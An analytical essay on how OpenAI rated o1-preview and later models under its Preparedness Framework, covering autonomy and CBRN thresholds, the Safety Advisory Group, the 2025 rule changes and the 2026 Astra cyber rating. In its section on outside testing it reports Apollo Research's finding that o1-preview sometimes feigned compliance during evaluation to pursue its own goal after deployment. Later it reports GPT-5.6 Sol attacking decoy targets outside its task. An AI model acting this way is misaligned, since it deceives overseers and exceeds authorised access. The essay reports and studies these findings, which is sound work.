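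OpenAI wrote that it rated autonomy Low because the models did not sufficiently advance "self-exfiltration, self-improvement, or resource acquisition capabilities". Self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of the company's control. The second part of the Medium definition requires none of these capabilities, so OpenAI's reason does not address it.

The Low rating has two reasonable defences. First, the framework does not specify how often a model has to succeed at coding tasks, so OpenAI may have considered 41% too unreliable. Second, OpenAI chose Agentless because it had not trained the o1 models to run code or edit files, and a model that only writes fixes while another program handles the rest is not very autonomous. The second defence is weaker because the definition explicitly allows basic scaffolding.

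Four months later, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI based the rating on the model's SWE-bench Verified results, which it said showed an "ability to competently execute well-specified coding tasks". This wording nearly matches the second part of the 2023 definition. Like o1-preview, o3-mini failed the main agentic tasks when OpenAI checked its work by hand.

o3-mini was not clearly better than o1-preview at coding under similar conditions. With Agentless, it solved 39% of the SWE-bench problems, slightly fewer than the final o1-preview had in September. A slightly different version of o3-mini solved 61% with an internal OpenAI tool for editing and debugging files. The full o1 model had solved 48% with Agentless without getting a Medium, so the 61% was probably decisive. OpenAI did not report how o1-preview would have done with the same tool.

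o1-preview even beat o3-mini on some of the other autonomy tests in the January card. It had the highest overall score on the agentic tasks. It also did best on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, where it won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them when it had ten attempts. This was more than ten percentage points above o3-mini.

Better scaffolding can greatly raise scores on these tests. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems with the best public scaffolds. A month later, it reported 33.2% for the same model. The two tests used slightly different sets of problems, but this is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

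o1-preview's Low may therefore partly reflect the tools that OpenAI gave it. Medium would have been the better rating under the 2023 definition.

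## The Safety Advisory Group and the rule for release

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below in every category, and to continue developing a model only if every post-mitigation score was High or below. OpenAI could therefore have released o1-preview even if it had also rated the model Medium for autonomy.

| Highest level after mitigation | Release | Further development |
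|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Critical | Not allowed | Not allowed, except to make the model safer |

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, approves of the separate thresholds for release and further training. But the rule is lenient below High, since OpenAI could release a model that fell just short of High in all four categories without adding any mitigations.

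o1-preview and o1-mini were Medium before mitigation, so they qualified for release before their safety training counted for anything. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gave that training no credit in the ratings, although it had clearly made a difference. On StrongReject, an academic benchmark that scores models against the most effective jailbreaks for each prompt, OpenAI reported 84% for o1-preview and 22% for GPT-4o.

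The SAG's caution did not affect the release, because a model rated Medium could be released. It would have mattered only if a model had been rated High before mitigation.

### If the CBRN rating had been High

If the SAG had concluded that o1-preview could help someone with basic biology training create a CBRN threat, OpenAI would have had to tighten its security against theft, however well the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI's suggested measures include limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments.

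OpenAI would also have had to hold back o1-preview until mitigations brought its CBRN score down to Medium, though it could have continued training the model in the meantime.

Refusal training alone would probably not have been enough for OpenAI to release the model. If the SAG had been as cautious as it was in September 2024, it would have rated the model High after mitigation too, which would have barred release. To rate it lower, the SAG would have had to rely on refusals that automated jailbreaks overcame more than half the time.

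The framework also mentions the option of restricting deployment to trusted parties. If o1-preview had been rated High, for example, OpenAI might have given it to vetted laboratories but not to the public. The actual model went straight into ChatGPT and the company's API, which developers use to build on its models, according to OpenAI's *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024).

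### Who makes the decision

The Preparedness Framework includes an example of how OpenAI would handle a newly trained model with a High risk for persuasion. The Preparedness team puts the new risk level and the evidence for it in a monthly report. The SAG assesses the case and agrees on a mitigation plan. Its chair then forwards the case to OpenAI's leadership, with reasons and proposed next steps, and shares it with the board of directors. Leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

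"Leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates. Sam Altman therefore had the final decision on o1-preview by default. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, in consultation with the board. Members serve for a year, though leadership can reappoint them, and the chair makes final decisions for the group.

The SAG is advisory and has no veto. OpenAI asked it to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as a last resort. Leadership can act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executives bound by the release rule can rewrite it unless the board stops them.

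Under the framework, the SAG is supposed to recommend risk levels for leadership to approve. The o1 card gives it a larger role. OpenAI wrote that the group "classified" the models and "determines a risk level for each category". The card doesn't mention a decision by leadership.

"Classified" may have been shorthand for a recommendation that leadership accepted, or leadership may have left the ratings to the SAG and decided only on the release. The formal arrangement doesn't seem to have changed, since OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) again described the SAG as making recommendations to leadership.

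Neither the framework nor the card names the SAG's members or chair. The card thanks dozens of people but doesn't identify any of them as a member, so readers can't tell whether the group included a biologist, or whether any of its members were also responsible for getting the model released.

More is public about the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its leaders were board chair Bret Taylor, directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

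Four days after the o1-preview release, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) confirmed that the committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI did not publish either group's conclusions or report whether anyone had questioned a rating.

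In the same announcement, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee and the board could delay a release until the company addressed their safety concerns. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported the next day that Altman was no longer a member. He was therefore probably still on the committee when it reviewed o1-preview, and so was helping to oversee his own decision. The new arrangement removed this conflict of interest, but too late to affect that release.

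### Ratings for a near-final model

Most of the published results behind the ratings come from a near-final o1-preview that was weaker than the released model on several tests. The pre-mitigation results only partly make up for this. They come from a version without safety training, which should show the most the model can do, but the released o1-preview beat it by about six percentage points on ProtocolQA and three on SWE-bench Verified, and the two were about equal on the hacking puzzles.

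This hardly affects the Medium rating for CBRN, since a stronger model only strengthens the case for at least Medium. But it makes High harder to rule out, and it matters for the Low ratings, where a better score could have pushed the model over the threshold.

The SWE-bench score rose by 13 percentage points between the near-final and final versions, although OpenAI warned only that the production model's scores "may vary slightly" from those in the card. OpenAI did not explain why it left the autonomy rating unchanged.

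The SAG may have seen many more final scores than the few published in the card, because OpenAI ran a final sweep of evaluations on the two model families before launch. Publishing all the final scores would have removed most of the doubt.

### Who checks OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI designs the tests, sets the thresholds, decides the ratings and benefits commercially from a release. This gives it an incentive to interpret borderline results generously, even if everyone involved is honest.

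In the framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and mitigations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. It set no schedule, leaving the SAG to decide how often audits took place. Leadership or the board could also request one. OpenAI could therefore release several models without an audit and still keep its promise.

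OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an audit of the o1-preview ratings, and the card doesn't mention one, but several outside organisations tested the models. METR had an early version of o1-preview from 26 August and a later one from 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also evaluated o1-preview.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested whether the models could scheme, which it defines as gaming their oversight to achieve a goal. In one set of tests, Apollo strongly pushed o1-preview towards a goal that conflicted with its developer's. The model then found evidence that it would be deployed only if it followed the developer's wishes. It sometimes complied during testing so that it could pursue its own goal after deployment.

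Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. It believed the model could not cause a catastrophe by scheming, but acknowledged that its tests were not designed to rule this out.

Outside testing like this can reveal risks a company has missed, but it doesn't check the company's ratings. To check them, an auditor would have needed OpenAI's unpublished thresholds and the evidence the SAG saw. It is also unclear whether Apollo's findings affected any rating. The framework puts deception under persuasion, but the card reports Apollo's work in a separate section and doesn't mention it when explaining the persuasion rating.

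### How the rule changed in 2025

The web page for the o1 card still included both rules after OpenAI revised it in December 2024. OpenAI restated them as current policy in February 2025 and promised a revised framework later that year. It published version 2 of the framework on 15 April.

OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in version 2, explaining that they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This was true of o1-preview, whose Medium rating for CBRN required no extra security and did not limit its release. But without the lower levels, GPT-4o and o1-preview would both simply have been below High, and the public could not have seen the increase in CBRN risk from their ratings.

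OpenAI also changed what High means in biology and chemistry. A model now reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The fixed date makes the test stricter in one way, because a model's help still counts even if earlier chatbots already offered it.

In another way, the new definition is looser. Under the 2023 framework, a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. Version 2 covers novel threats developed by experts only at Critical, and only if the threats are highly dangerous.

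The framework no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI now limits the framework to risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria and chose to address it through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

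OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a "Research Category", which it studies but does not track as closely. It did the same with most of model autonomy, and kept only the AI self-improvement part as a tracked category.

The SAG's position barely changed. Leadership still appoints its members, makes all final decisions and can act without it. The Safety and Security Committee took over the board's role in overseeing those decisions. The SAG now reviews a Capabilities Report for each model the framework covers and, if the model reaches High, a Safeguards Report on the planned protections.

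The biggest change is the condition for releasing a High model. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, rather than a Medium score after mitigation. OpenAI can argue, for example, that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

OpenAI reasonably called its old method of repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed". A model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score, but the score doesn't show how easily someone could jailbreak it.

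One advantage of the old rule was that Medium had a published definition. "Sufficiently" leaves much more to the judgement of the SAG and leadership.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, determine that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

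OpenAI dropped its promise to have outsiders audit the evaluations. It committed instead to independent testing of a model's capabilities if it decides that a release warrants it and if the testing is "available and feasible".

### High and Critical ratings for cybersecurity

OpenAI first had to apply the new release condition to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model's system card described it as the company's first launch treated as High for cybersecurity, which OpenAI did as a precaution. OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that its new models posed a High cyber risk, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), and planned to give cyberdefence workers tiered access to stronger capabilities.

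Six months later, OpenAI was considering a Critical rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a coming model called Astra. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the break-in and Astra's possible capabilities as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

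OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

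Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's rating to High before developing it further and to Medium before releasing it. Version 2, from April 2025, instead required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Version 2 did not define that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

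Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI's September post on Astra described the safeguards required for critical capabilities but still linked to the announcement of version 2 as the framework in force. No newer version appears to be public yet. OpenAI therefore seems to have set the standard for a Critical model at about the same time as it decided that Astra met it.

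Astra's release terms resemble the "trusted parties" option from 2023, but they restrict the model's strongest abilities instead of the whole model. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

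The broadly available version has safeguards that can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that when an action is flagged, a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review it, while a task run through the API stops.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, a large improvement over the 59% refused by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though about one request in twelve still got through. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break into prohibited systems when a task was difficult. Astra stayed within its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests without production safeguards. The 2023 framework had required similar evidence that Critical models would not start Critical-level tasks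 unless someone explicitly told them to.

The internal bodies behind the ratings may also be changing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. The company had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas version 2 of the framework requires the group to review every covered deployment. This could be loose wording in a blog post, or it could mean that the SAG's review is becoming optional.
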